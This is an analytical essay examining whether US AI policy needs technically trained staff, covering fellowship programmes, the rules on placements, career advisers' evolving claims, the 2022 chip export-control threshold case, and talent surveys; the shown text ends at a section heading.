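# Does AI policy need technically trained people? The claims of career advisers and funders, and the record of placements

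## Policy fellowships and the meaning of technical training

AI policy is the work of deciding which rules, budgets and standards should apply to artificial intelligence, and carrying them out. In the United States, this work happens in Congress, federal agencies, think tanks and AI companies. Since the late 2010s, some career advisers, philanthropic funders and fellowship programmes have argued that these places have too few technically trained people. By this they mean people with a degree or work experience in computer science, machine learning, computing hardware, information security or a similar quantitative field. Their main remedy is the policy fellowship, which selects and trains people, and pays or arranges their salary while they work in a government office or think tank.

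A handful of organisations dominate the debate, and a leading career adviser and one of the main fellowships have drawn on the same funder. The adviser, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Its main funder, according to a disclaimer in its *Technical governance* career review, is Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy ran its own technology policy fellowship in 2021–22 and was the initial funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported Horizon's initial funding in 2023, when Horizon was a year old.

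TechCongress places technologists only in Congress, and has placed nearly 140 there since 2015, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The oldest programme belongs to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*. It began with seven fellows in congressional offices in 1973, according to AAAS's *Program History*. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, with 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. Only six of the 38 are in a special AI cohort.

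### The kinds of policy job

Congress employs two main kinds of policy staff: personal staff, who serve one member across many subjects, and committee staff, who specialise and draft most detailed legislation. The Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions* divides a senator's personal office into administration, legislation, communications and constituent services, with the policy jobs under legislation. In an ordinary week, a legislative staffer might write a memo on another member's bill, meet lobbyists and advocates, draft questions for a hearing, answer letters from voters, and set all of it aside when the news changes. Staffers often work fifty or sixty hours a week when Congress is in session.

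Even fellows hired as technologists rarely work only on AI. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows for 2026, ten in personal offices and five on committees. The fellow with Representative Matt Van Epps covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, natural resources, the environment, financial services, trade and education. The fellow with the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee covers export controls and semiconductors. A background in chip design would presumably be useful every day in the committee post but only occasionally in Van Epps' office.

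It is hard to say how much staff like these shape the law. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* prominently quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95 per cent of the detailed drafting and negotiating. The same review acknowledges that there is little evidence on this, and it draws on a few academic studies, some journalism and memoir, and conversations with four people.

Agency staff carry out the laws that Congress passes. The most important agencies for AI are two parts of the Department of Commerce, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and benchmarks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls on chips. In the call for its 2021–22 fellowship, Open Philanthropy described the agency fellow's work as research and analysis, writing and editing policy documents, coordinating with other agencies, and briefing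 colleagues and leaders. Much of that is desk work among other officials, and Open Philanthropy asked for both expertise and the ability to manage "social and bureaucratic dynamics."

Think tanks have no formal power. Their staff publish reports and brief officials in the hope that somebody in government will take up their ideas. Junior staff help with research and organise events, while experienced staff lead their own projects. Policy and governance teams at AI companies work on security, model evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), and their company's own rules for releasing more capable models. Policy fellowships do not normally place people in these companies, which are relevant here mostly as rival employers. They pay technical staff much more than government or think tanks do, and 80,000 Hours notes that the gap widens with seniority.

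### How a fellowship works

Horizon's call for its 2027 cohort, reposted for students in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, describes the usual sequence. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. The deadline was the end of August 2026, with most offers due by the end of November. From January to March, new fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host office (a congressional office, agency or think tank). Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews, but fellows choose where to apply and hosts choose whom to take. Work starts around the summer and lasts twelve months, or six for junior fellows, with a possible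 second term.

TechCongress fellows also start with an orientation, where they learn which parts of Congress handle each policy issue and how to find an office that suits them. Equal numbers then work for Democrats and Republicans.

Once the fellow arrives, the host office directs the work. AAAS (2026) asks the fellow's mentor there to provide work that suits someone with doctoral-level experience and to meet the fellow regularly, ideally for at least half an hour every other week. But no programme can guarantee that an office will use the skills the fellow was chosen for. One 2026 TechCongress fellow is helping the House Appropriations Committee track its own proceedings more efficiently, which may well be valuable but is not AI policy.

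Pay varies widely. For 2026, TechCongress offered annual rates of $73,500 to early-career fellows and $96,750 to mid-career fellows. Horizon offers $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to a new senior grade. A 2026 Federation of American Scientists advertisement, *Congressional Fellow*, offers $154,000. Horizon and TechCongress pay their fellows themselves, so the host gets a full-time worker without paying a salary.

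That arrangement needs a legal basis, because federal ethics law generally forbids officials to take outside pay for government work. For executive agencies, the main basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which allows temporary exchanges of staff between federal agencies and state governments, universities and certain other bodies, including some nonprofits. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires that one of the nonprofit's principal functions be to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management, and that the receiving agency certify this. An assignment can last two years, and the parties can agree to two more.

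The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) oversees the scheme. Under OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance, someone "on detail" remains an employee of the home organisation while working in the agency. The two employers agree in writing who bears the cost, and the agency may pay all, some or none of it. The person must already have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days in a career position, so a nonprofit cannot hire someone and immediately place them in an agency. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies throughout the assignment, so the person may not take part in a matter in which the home organisation has a financial interest. They may lead a project but may not write a federal employee's annual performance rating.

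Agencies make little use of the Act. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, examined four agencies that seemed likely to be frequent users, including the Department of Defense and NASA. It found that outsiders on these assignments made up less than 1 per cent of each agency's civilian workforce in every fiscal year from 2016 to 2020. It also found that OPM lacked complete data on the scheme across government, so anyone counting AI fellows must rely on the programmes' own figures.

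The IPA regulation covers the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of members or committees. Fellows in those offices serve under each chamber's own rules. The House Ethics Committee lets an office temporarily take on a fellow from a mid-career education programme while the fellow's employer pays, and advises that an organisation with no tie to a congressional office should run the programme. Both chambers also restrict fellows from work that touches their sponsor's interests, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight describes in *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. On paper, these fellowships are meant first to educate the fellow and second to meet the office's need for expertise.

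A fellowship does not automatically become a permanent job. OPM tells agencies that they "should not offer permanent appointments" to people on IPA assignments and that the scheme is not a mechanism for changing careers. That fits poorly with programmes whose stated aim is to launch careers in public service. A fellow who wants to stay in government will generally have to win a different post through ordinary hiring. Hiring is less restricted in Congress, where members set their own employment policies (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional Staff*, 2025). An office that likes its fellow can hire them if it has a vacancy and the money.

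### Technical governance and technical people

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". This meaning is narrower and more useful than the one some writers give "technical governance", which covers anything technical people do in policy. Work in the narrower sense can show where a rule is needed, for instance by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can help officials choose between rules by showing which of them would work. It can also make a rule enforceable, as when researchers develop tests that let an outside auditor examine a model without seeing its inner workings. The paper distinguishes all of this from research that directly makes AI systems safer.

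Export controls on chips illustrate the difference between technical governance and ordinary policy work. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification changed to bring it below the threshold. Designing a threshold that is harder to evade is technical governance, and so is finding a way to verify where a chip has ended up. Advising a senator on how to vote on an export control bill is an ordinary policy job, even if the adviser has a doctorate in computer architecture.

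The 80,000 Hours review defines technical governance more broadly, to include research posts, jobs explaining technical ideas to officials, and work "closer to traditional policy or bureaucratic work". In the narrow sense, technical governance needs technical training more or less by definition, since solving a problem in cryptography, for example, requires knowing cryptography. Whether a legislative assistant needs technical training is an open question, and evidence about research posts does not settle it.

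The meaning of "technical" also varies among the programmes. AAAS takes doctoral scientists and experienced engineers from any discipline, so a marine biologist qualifies. TechCongress began by looking for degrees or experience in science and engineering, Khan writes, and has since taken journalists, economists and public health researchers. Horizon's call mentions historians and lawyers among its past fellows and accepts "deep self-study" as a sign of expertise. The programmes may have good reasons for this breadth, but it means that a figure about fellows may include people with no training in machine learning or hardware.

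### Four claims in one

The statement "AI policy needs technical people" combines four claims: that such people are scarce, that the jobs need their training, that they stay in policy, and that they change what governments do. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

A shortage exists where employers have funded posts that they cannot fill at the pay they offer, which is different from a need for which no post exists. Congress might be better off with fifty more cryptographers, but a cryptographer will not find work there if no office has budgeted for one. As evidence of strong demand from hosts, Open Philanthropy's call reported that TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow selected in 2020, and that 100 offices had been interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019. Those ratios are high, but the offices would not have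 to pay the fellows, and many offices would take free help that they would never fund themselves.

People can also be scarce without being necessary. Very few people can design tamper-resistant chips, for example, but hardly any jobs on Capitol Hill would require that skill. 80,000 Hours says that people with quantitative backgrounds are "badly undersupplied" in policy, and also that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often enough for officials to value them highly. These claims are compatible but in some tension, because American universities award tens of thousands of such degrees every year. If a bachelor's degree is enough, the shortage would have to be of graduates willing to take a pay cut, move to Washington and do political work, rather than of people with the knowledge. A programme might recruit such graduates quite differently from people with rare expertise.

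Retention, the share of former fellows who hold policy jobs after the fellowship, depends heavily on which jobs and which fellows one counts. Horizon says in its call that over 90 per cent of its alumni moved into full-time roles "in policy and government", while an earlier assessment, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gave 100 per cent for "policy and public service roles". Both categories can include jobs outside government, and neither figure shows how many alumni are still in those roles after five years. Retention also doesn't measure a fellow's influence, since someone who corrects a definition in one bill and goes back to industry may have done more than someone who spends twenty years in an agency writing memos that nobody reads.

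The claim about outcomes is the hardest to test because it depends on what would have happened without the fellow or the programme. Suppose a fellow drafts a clause on model testing and it becomes law. Without the fellow, a lawyer on the committee might have called two professors and written much the same clause, or another member might have introduced it. Without the programme, the fellow might have reached Washington by some other route. Scarcity matters here too, since a fellow makes less difference if someone equally knowledgeable could easily have taken their place. Fellows might also change policy even if their technical training is irrelevant. An understaffed office that gains a capable full-time worker at no cost will probably get more done whatever that worker studied, so a fair test of technical training would compare the technologist with a lawyer or historian provided on the same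 free terms, rather than with no additional worker.

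## The career advisers' case

80,000 Hours has steered readers towards AI policy since at least 2017, but its message to technically trained readers has changed. It first told them that knowledge of AI was useful in a policy career, so long as they also learned policy. It now tells them that there are far more open roles than people qualified to fill them. Much of the evidence it has published comes from within effective altruism, the movement it belongs to, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

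### How the advice changed

Miles Brundage wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, an early careers guide for 80,000 Hours, while he was a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The organisation had just launched the guide when Wiblin (2017) interviewed him about the field in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. In the guide, Brundage called a technical background in AI "an important and relatively rare asset in policy work", but said it had to be combined with policy expertise. He suggested that technical people find a collaborator who already had some.

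Brundage treated AI as one discipline among several, and recommended some familiarity with political science, law, economics and philosophy. The experts he described as underrepresented in AI policy were specialists in security and intelligence. He set a fairly low bar for AI itself, which was reading about three papers a week and knowing enough to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference. He gave no figure for how rare technical people were in policy. He also thought research was the urgent part, and that putting long-term AI policy into practice would probably not become especially critical for years.

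In 2019, 80,000 Hours hired Niel Bowerman as its specialist in AI policy careers and published a long article urging Americans to enter the field. A summary, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, lists the people it consulted: three senior US government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and a looser group of academic advisers, AI researchers and foundation staff. The advice was aimed particularly at people who could get into a top graduate school in "law, policy, international relations or machine learning", so a technical degree was one of four options.

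80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) has a section on the AI skills shortage in government, based on what people told the organisation. Senior staff in governments and AI companies said they struggled to hire experienced AI people, and speakers at every national security and technology conference the organisation attended lamented the government's lack of expertise. 80,000 Hours guessed that much of this demand was for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists. It added that policy staff with technical expertise "also seem to be in demand", a hedge that later versions of the claim omitted.

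The revised article also contains the only arithmetic in the advisers' case. 80,000 Hours thought that at least 20 senior offices would probably be involved in decisions about advanced AI, and wanted at least one person in each who understood the issues. If a typical entrant has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a senior role, 200 people should start out (20 divided by 0.1). Both inputs are guesses, and a 5 per cent chance would give 400 people, while a 20 per cent chance would give 100. More importantly, 200 is the number of entrants 80,000 Hours would like to see, and nobody counted the jobs available to them. The organisation warns that such a number ignores what those people would otherwise have done, and that each extra expert adds less than the one before.

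*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) made a different argument, that engineering could serve governance. The forum post was written for readers who thought they had to choose between technical alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and non-technical governance. It suggested that hardware engineers could design devices that count the computations a chip performs, so that an agency could monitor how much computing power a data centre uses. Specialists in heat and electromagnetism could find ways to locate hidden data centres, and security engineers could protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. It also suggested forecasting, work on standards and advising policymakers on what is feasible.

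Almost all of this is technical governance in the narrow sense, so the case for technical people is strong. A tamper-proof chip monitor, for example, needs an engineer. The evidence that engineers were scarce was one involved expert's estimate that 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing such work with a focus on especially large-scale risks. According to a footnote, many more people did similar work for other reasons. Readers will also need a lot of initiative, according to the post, because few career pipelines existed. The low headcount could therefore mean either that employers looked for engineers and couldn't find them, or that hardly anyone was paying for the work.

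After ChatGPT came out, the advice became more direct. *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a condensed version of an 80,000 Hours review, describes how interest in regulating AI grew over late 2022 and 2023. In a March 2024 newsletter post, *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, 80,000 Hours told technical readers that they might be better suited to AI policy than they thought, and that the field needed people who knew machine learning, information security or computing hardware.

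The current technical governance review goes further still. In it, 80,000 Hours says that policy organisations mostly lack enough staff who can follow a machine learning paper, understand a hardware supply chain or judge a model evaluation report. It calls the path particularly strong for people with technical backgrounds, even those who had never considered governance. It also says that open roles far outnumber qualified people, but gives no count of either. The review is labelled as based on an in-depth investigation and mentions conversations with several experts, so 80,000 Hours may well have more evidence for this claim than it has published, but readers cannot check it.

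The shift is partly a response to the growth in AI legislation, of which there was little in 2017 and a lot by 2024. But Brundage paired technical knowledge with policy expertise, and over the years the advice has become closer to a general call for technical people. Confidence in that advice has grown faster than the published evidence for it.

### Policies that fail on technical detail

The advice has changed, but the best argument has stayed much the same. Politicians can agree on what they want from AI policy and still not get it, because the result depends on details that few of them understand. 80,000 Hours gives three examples: how a rule defines a high-performance chip, how an inspector checks a company's safety claim, and what a model evaluation can and cannot reveal.

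In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) support this in more detail than the advisers do. (Some of them later wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.) They read policy texts from three jurisdictions: the European Union's AI Act; the United States' Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has no legal force, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI; and China's rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes. They picked out requirements on data, computing power, models and outputs, and compared each with what researchers could do at the time.

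The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is high-impact, and so subject to closer scrutiny, once its developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission. But Reuel and colleagues point out that nobody had a method for verifying whether someone was training a large model. Chips that report or limit their own computations had only been proposed. The rule would therefore have been hard to enforce against a company that passed the threshold without reporting it.

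The AI Act and the executive order also relied on tests of what models can do, but many kinds of risk had no test, and researchers disagreed about how far to trust the tests that existed. The AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems to have suitable statistical properties, with attention to bias, but researchers have no agreed technical definition of fairness. Chinese providers of recommendation algorithms must stop the spread of "negative information", but no technique for aligning a model with a set of values works every time.

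Fixing this would mostly take research. If nobody can verify a hidden training run, a computer scientist on the Commission's staff can't do it either. These gaps therefore support paying for technical governance research, the first of the paper's two recommendations, more than they support placing technologists in legislative offices. A technical adviser could still have usefully warned the drafters that a requirement was ahead of the science. The warning might not have changed the text, though, since legislators sometimes demand a technique that doesn't exist to make an industry invent it. Reuel and colleagues also don't count the requirements that existing techniques could meet, so their examples show that the problem is real but not what share of AI rules has it.

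Reuel and colleagues' second recommendation is closer to the advisers' case. They argue that governments need technical expertise to set priorities, turn them into precise rules, and enforce those rules against companies that know far more than the regulator. In their example, the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of flight-control software called MCAS. The agency misclassified it as low-risk, and it escaped closer scrutiny before two fatal crashes. The example fits awkwardly with the claim that regulators simply need more technical people, because the agency already had engineers. They lacked an understanding of one particular system, and Reuel and colleagues also mention limited resources and pressure from industry as causes.

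The paper acknowledges that there is "little empirical evidence" on how prepared governments are to govern AI. Its main evidence of a shortage of technically trained staff is that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while over 65 per cent went to the private sector and over 25 per cent stayed in academia. The source for those percentages dates from 2017, before every law and order in the comparison. The percentages also don't measure how many government jobs were open to graduates, so they cannot show that agencies had posts they couldn't fill. Reuel and colleagues cite other reports that raise concerns about a shortage in Britain and Germany as well as the United States, and note that researchers who move to the public sector take a large pay cut.

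### The chip that fell below the threshold

80,000 Hours builds its version of the argument around export controls on chips, and what this example proves depends on its details.

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, one for processing power and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes a second. That speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. For Chinese customers, Nvidia produced the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so the rule did not cover it.

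The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule. Kendler (2022) introduced it as the bureau's own at a public briefing, in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. In *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), a note to clients, the law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote that the bureau's Regulatory Policy team writes the regulations, and that the rule explained why the team had been so hard to reach for the previous two weeks. The White House also took an interest. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2022), noted that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had previewed the rule in a September speech. The firm connected the rule to his wish to rethink the old policy of keeping only a "relative" lead over competitors.

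The procedure gave outsiders little chance to help. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before taking public comments. A university engineer who would have quickly spotted the gap had no formal opportunity to point it out beforehand. But Nvidia had some warning, because the government had sent it and its competitor AMD notices in late August limiting their exports.

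80,000 Hours doesn't say who chose the two tests, what technical staff the bureau had, or whether anyone there foresaw a chip like the A800, so it is unclear whether the bureau lacked technical people. Perhaps nobody involved knew enough about chip design to see that Nvidia could slow the connection and leave everything else alone. If so, the example supports the advisers' case. But perhaps an engineer did see it, and a superior accepted the risk. Restricting only chips that met both tests would spare gaming graphics cards, which can be very powerful but exchange data with other chips slowly. A narrower rule also costs American companies fewer sales. If that was the reasoning, another engineer would have made no difference, and the failure, if it was one, was one of political judgement.

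In October 2023 the bureau replaced the rule's parameters, but that doesn't settle the question either. Export Compliance Daily reported that one of the most notable changes was a "performance density threshold", which limits processing power relative to chip size. Officials said it would capture both the A800 and a similar chip called the H800. So a year after the first rule, somebody in government, or advising it, knew enough to write a tighter one. That person may have joined in the meantime, or may have been there all along but unable to win the argument until the A800 appeared.

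Some of the trouble would arise with any numerical threshold. Once the government publishes a number, a company with good engineers and customers to keep will design chips that fall just below it. A skilled drafter can choose a measure that a company can't lower without making the chip much worse at the thing the government is worried about. Data exchange speed was a poor choice by that standard. This is a good reason to involve people who understand chips in the drafting, and it is the part of the advisers' argument that holds despite the uncertainty about who knew what. The example shows a need for technical knowledge, but not that the knowledge was missing, let alone that the bureau had a vacancy it couldn't fill.

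A newer case in the same review has a similar weakness. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips by renting them through the cloud. 80,000 Hours cites the vote to show how widely politicians agree on the goal. The loophole seems to be at least as much a legal problem as a technical one, because export controls were developed for goods that cross borders, and nothing physical crosses a border when a company rents time on a chip abroad.

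### Technical readers who rule themselves out

When career advisers claim that technical people underrate their fit for policy, they are partly admitting their own influence. 80,000 Hours has for years recommended technical safety research as an extremely high-impact career, and still does. In the March 2024 post, it acknowledged that this sometimes gave readers with technical backgrounds the impression that research was the main path open to them, and it tried to correct that impression.

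That diagnosis is plausible, and 80,000 Hours is well placed to make it because its staff advise people individually. But the post includes no survey of readers, no count of people who had dismissed policy, and no record of what happened to those who changed their minds. Its claim that people misjudge themselves would be fairly easy to test by asking them what they believe and then following their applications.

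*Techies Wanted*, a forum post in the same vein, goes further. It argues that most of the available roles need neither an extensive political background nor unusually good social skills, contrary to what many people assume. This is in tension with 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, which advises readers that political and relationship-building skills matter as much as subject knowledge. It warns that Washington is heavy on networking, status and influence, and that someone breaking into a new part of the city might have 20 or 30 informational coffees. It suggests that people who find that culture draining consider research or technical governance.

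The two can both be right, because they cover different jobs. *Techies Wanted* includes research on model evaluations, information security and forecasting as well as policymaking and communication, and plenty of research jobs suit a shy engineer. A job in a senator's office is different because decisions there often get made in informal conversations, and members of Congress rely on people they like and trust because they don't have time to learn every subject. An engineer who applies to Capitol Hill after reading that most roles don't need social skills is relying on advice about a different job market.

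The argument is also missing a step, because being suited to policy doesn't make it the right choice. Someone might do well in a federal agency and still accomplish more in alignment research or information security at an AI company. The choice depends on comparative advantage, or how much a person gives up by taking one job over another, so a reader who underrates their ability in policy may still be right to stay out of it. To its credit, 80,000 Hours recommends that people try some highly technical work, a policy internship and a job in industry before they decide.

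### Modest credentials

The advisers' last main claim is that a person needs little technical training. In the March 2024 post, 80,000 Hours cited experts working in Washington who said that credentials some people would consider fairly modest, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science or a master's in machine learning, "can be highly sought after in policy roles". The current review says that people with such credentials "often find their knowledge is highly valued in DC". The new wording uses "often" instead of "can be" and doesn't mention the experts.

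Neither version gives the experts' names, their number or the offices they work in. There may be good reasons for this, since congressional staff rarely like to be quoted, but it leaves important questions open. A chief of staff who says she would love to have a computer science graduate might mean that she would hire one over a lawyer, or that she would be pleased if a legislative assistant she was hiring anyway had the degree. Even if colleagues value technically trained staff, that doesn't mean offices will offer them jobs.

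The rest of the advice suggests that a modest credential may be enough for a first job but not for a senior one. According to 80,000 Hours, senior government roles often require or strongly prefer a policy master's, a law degree or a relevant PhD, and these degrees can let people enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior one usually takes too long. It also says that experience in industry or technical research is often worth more than a generic policy background. This favours technical people, but it applies to work experience rather than a first degree.

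This claim is also in tension with the argument about technical detail. A drafter would need to know a fair amount about chip architecture and how companies train models to foresee that Nvidia could slow the A100's connection while keeping its processing power, and to judge how much that would hurt a customer training a large model. A typical bachelor's degree in computer science only introduces chip architecture and doesn't teach how companies train models. The advisers could answer that a generalist with the degree would at least know whom to ask and would understand the answer. That is a reasonable case for hiring such people, and 80,000 Hours comes close to making it when it reports that several experts consider being a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations one of the most useful skills. But the chip example supports hiring people who already know both subjects, and they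 are much rarer.

### The hiring interviews and leader surveys

Two other kinds of evidence circulate among people who give this advice: interviews with employers, and surveys of the leaders of effective altruist organisations.

For *Some talent needs in AI governance*, Clarke interviewed "a small number of people" who were hiring in research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. The interviews were semi-structured, so he had a set of topics but let the conversation range. He spoke to two further people about technical work. He doesn't give the number of employers, but he names two of the research organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Rethink Priorities. He cautions that an employer's interest in a type of person doesn't mean that a job is about to open.

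All the employers wanted people who could do policy development, which Clarke defines as working out concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do. Such people were scarce because the work requires both broad judgement about which policies are worth having and detailed knowledge of how an institution would carry them out. A scientific or technical degree was definitely not necessary for the research organisations, although comfort with numbers was useful. Think tanks wanted people who could learn technical subjects quickly. Weak writing held back some junior researchers, and Clarke thought writing ability was underrated.

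Clarke also describes hardware engineering, information security and machine learning as valuable to AI governance. He says that technical researchers who can handle vague questions are especially undersupplied, such as the question of how good decentralised training (training a model across many separate sites) will become. He notes that some well-defined technical problems can go to contractors who know nothing about AI governance. Vague questions need someone who knows the field, because much of the work is deciding exactly what to ask. This claim is more specific and more believable than the one 80,000 Hours makes. It concerns researchers with both deep expertise and strategic judgement, and it came out of the conversations with two people.

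The surveys are larger but address the question less directly. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked leaders which types of talent their own organisation and the movement as a whole would need more of. In 2018, the question covered the next five years, and each person could pick up to six types. The table gives the number who picked each type.

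| Survey | People surveyed | Government and policy experts: movement | Government and policy experts: own organisation | Machine learning or AI expertise: movement | Machine learning or AI expertise: own organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 38 | 23 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| 2018 | 37 | 23 | 7 | 19 | 11 |

Government and policy experts topped the list of what the movement needed in both years. Yet few leaders wanted to employ one, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it wasn't clear whether respondents had in mind jobs in government, jobs at outside policy organisations, or new organisations. Policy and machine learning expertise were also separate options, and respondents weren't asked about people trained in both. A leader who ticked both may have wanted policy experts for policy and machine learning experts for alignment research.

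These employers were also not the ones who hire for AI policy. The 2018 respondents included three people from 80,000 Hours and four from Open Philanthropy, and the survey's list of organisations includes no congressional office or federal agency. Some people skipped questions, so the 23 may be out of fewer than 37. 80,000 Hours was open about most of this. It warned that many answers would be gut reactions, and in April 2019 it added a note to both surveys saying its use of the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion.

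The *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, a similar survey that Rethink Priorities worked on with the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, asked 25 people at a meeting of movement leaders to rate skills from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and government and policy expertise was also among the most valued skills. Attendees rated a wide range of technical skills lower. The organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding, which may have raised the scores for management and media skills. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of the heads of about 38 AI safety organisations. They are closer to actual vacancies, but they hire for their own field, not for Congress.

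The 2024 ratings put policy expertise above technical skill, which seems to count against the advisers. But the ratings could also help their case if technical skill scored lower because effective altruism already has plenty of it. When software development scored badly in 2018, 80,000 Hours suspected that the movement already had enough people who could do it. If effective altruism has more technical people than it can use, and government has too few, then career advisers should persuade some of them to move. The surveys can support the claim of a surplus in effective altruism, but somebody would have to ask the government whether it has a shortage.

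## The funders' case and the objection to funder-paid advisers

Philanthropic funders could address the supposed shortage by paying people's salaries, which career advisers could not do. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started with its 2021–22 fellowship. In its call for applicants, it argued briefly that AI and biotechnology could profoundly shape society, that American policy would affect how both developed, and that fellowships were a proven way to let people try policy work.

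Critics later objected that a foundation with strong views about AI was paying people who advised Congress on it. This objection and the funders' case both start from the premise that many congressional offices know too little about AI to judge the advice they get.

### Why pay for another organisation's staff

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues in its evaluation of Horizon that government hiring is slow and hard to navigate, and that government jobs pay scientists and technologists much less than companies do. A fellowship avoids both problems for a year or two, because the funder covers the salary and the host office doesn't need a vacancy or a budget for the post.

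Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Open Philanthropy's fellowship and then co-founded Horizon, gave pay less weight. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he said that most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, far less than they could earn in industry. He didn't want to offer too much, because that would attract people who wouldn't accept a government salary afterwards. Horizon has since raised the base salary by $25,000, which may make it more likely to attract such people.

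Zwetsloot thought the main obstacle was cultural. Engineers and government hiring managers often want to work together but don't find each other. He got the idea for Horizon at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank he helped launch. When CSET was recruiting in 2019, many people knew the technology well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, which Zwetsloot considered a real loss to government.

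His story is better evidence than most of what the advisers offer, because it describes how an employer filled real vacancies. But CSET could find technical people and often preferred somebody else, even though it worked entirely on technology. People who already knew both AI and policy were presumably scarce, and when CSET couldn't get both, it often put policy experience first. A fellowship changes the employer's decision because the funder pays to teach the technologist about policy, and the host gets a year to find out whether the person is any good.

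Open Philanthropy also cited AAAS, TechCongress and the Scoville Fellowship, which places recent graduates in peace and security organisations, as successful programmes of a similar kind. Its evidence of success was about placement. Besides the ratios of offers to fellows, it noted that its partner for the congressional track had placed every one of the dozens of people it had trained. That is reassuring for applicants, but it doesn't show what the fellows achieved once they were placed.

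The funders' most persuasive argument is that offices without technical staff may depend on lobbyists for expertise. A legislative assistant who can't tell whether a testing requirement would really cripple a company has to ask someone, and the company will readily answer. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that society cannot rely exclusively on companies to govern important technologies, and that government lacked independent expertise. An office might therefore need a technologist even if it has never advertised for one. But the same concern applies to anyone who supplies free expertise, including foundations, which can also have agendas.

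Organisations outside effective altruism have made similar claims. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, called the lack of talent the government's most conspicuous AI deficit in its 2021 final report. The Ford Foundation and others have promoted "public interest technology", modelled on public interest law, to draw more technologists into public service. Their agreement carries some weight because their priorities differ from Open Philanthropy's. But the commission was concerned with defence and intelligence agencies, which build and buy AI systems, and a shortage of engineers to build those systems would not show that a Senate office needs an engineer.

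### From a trial grant to an institute

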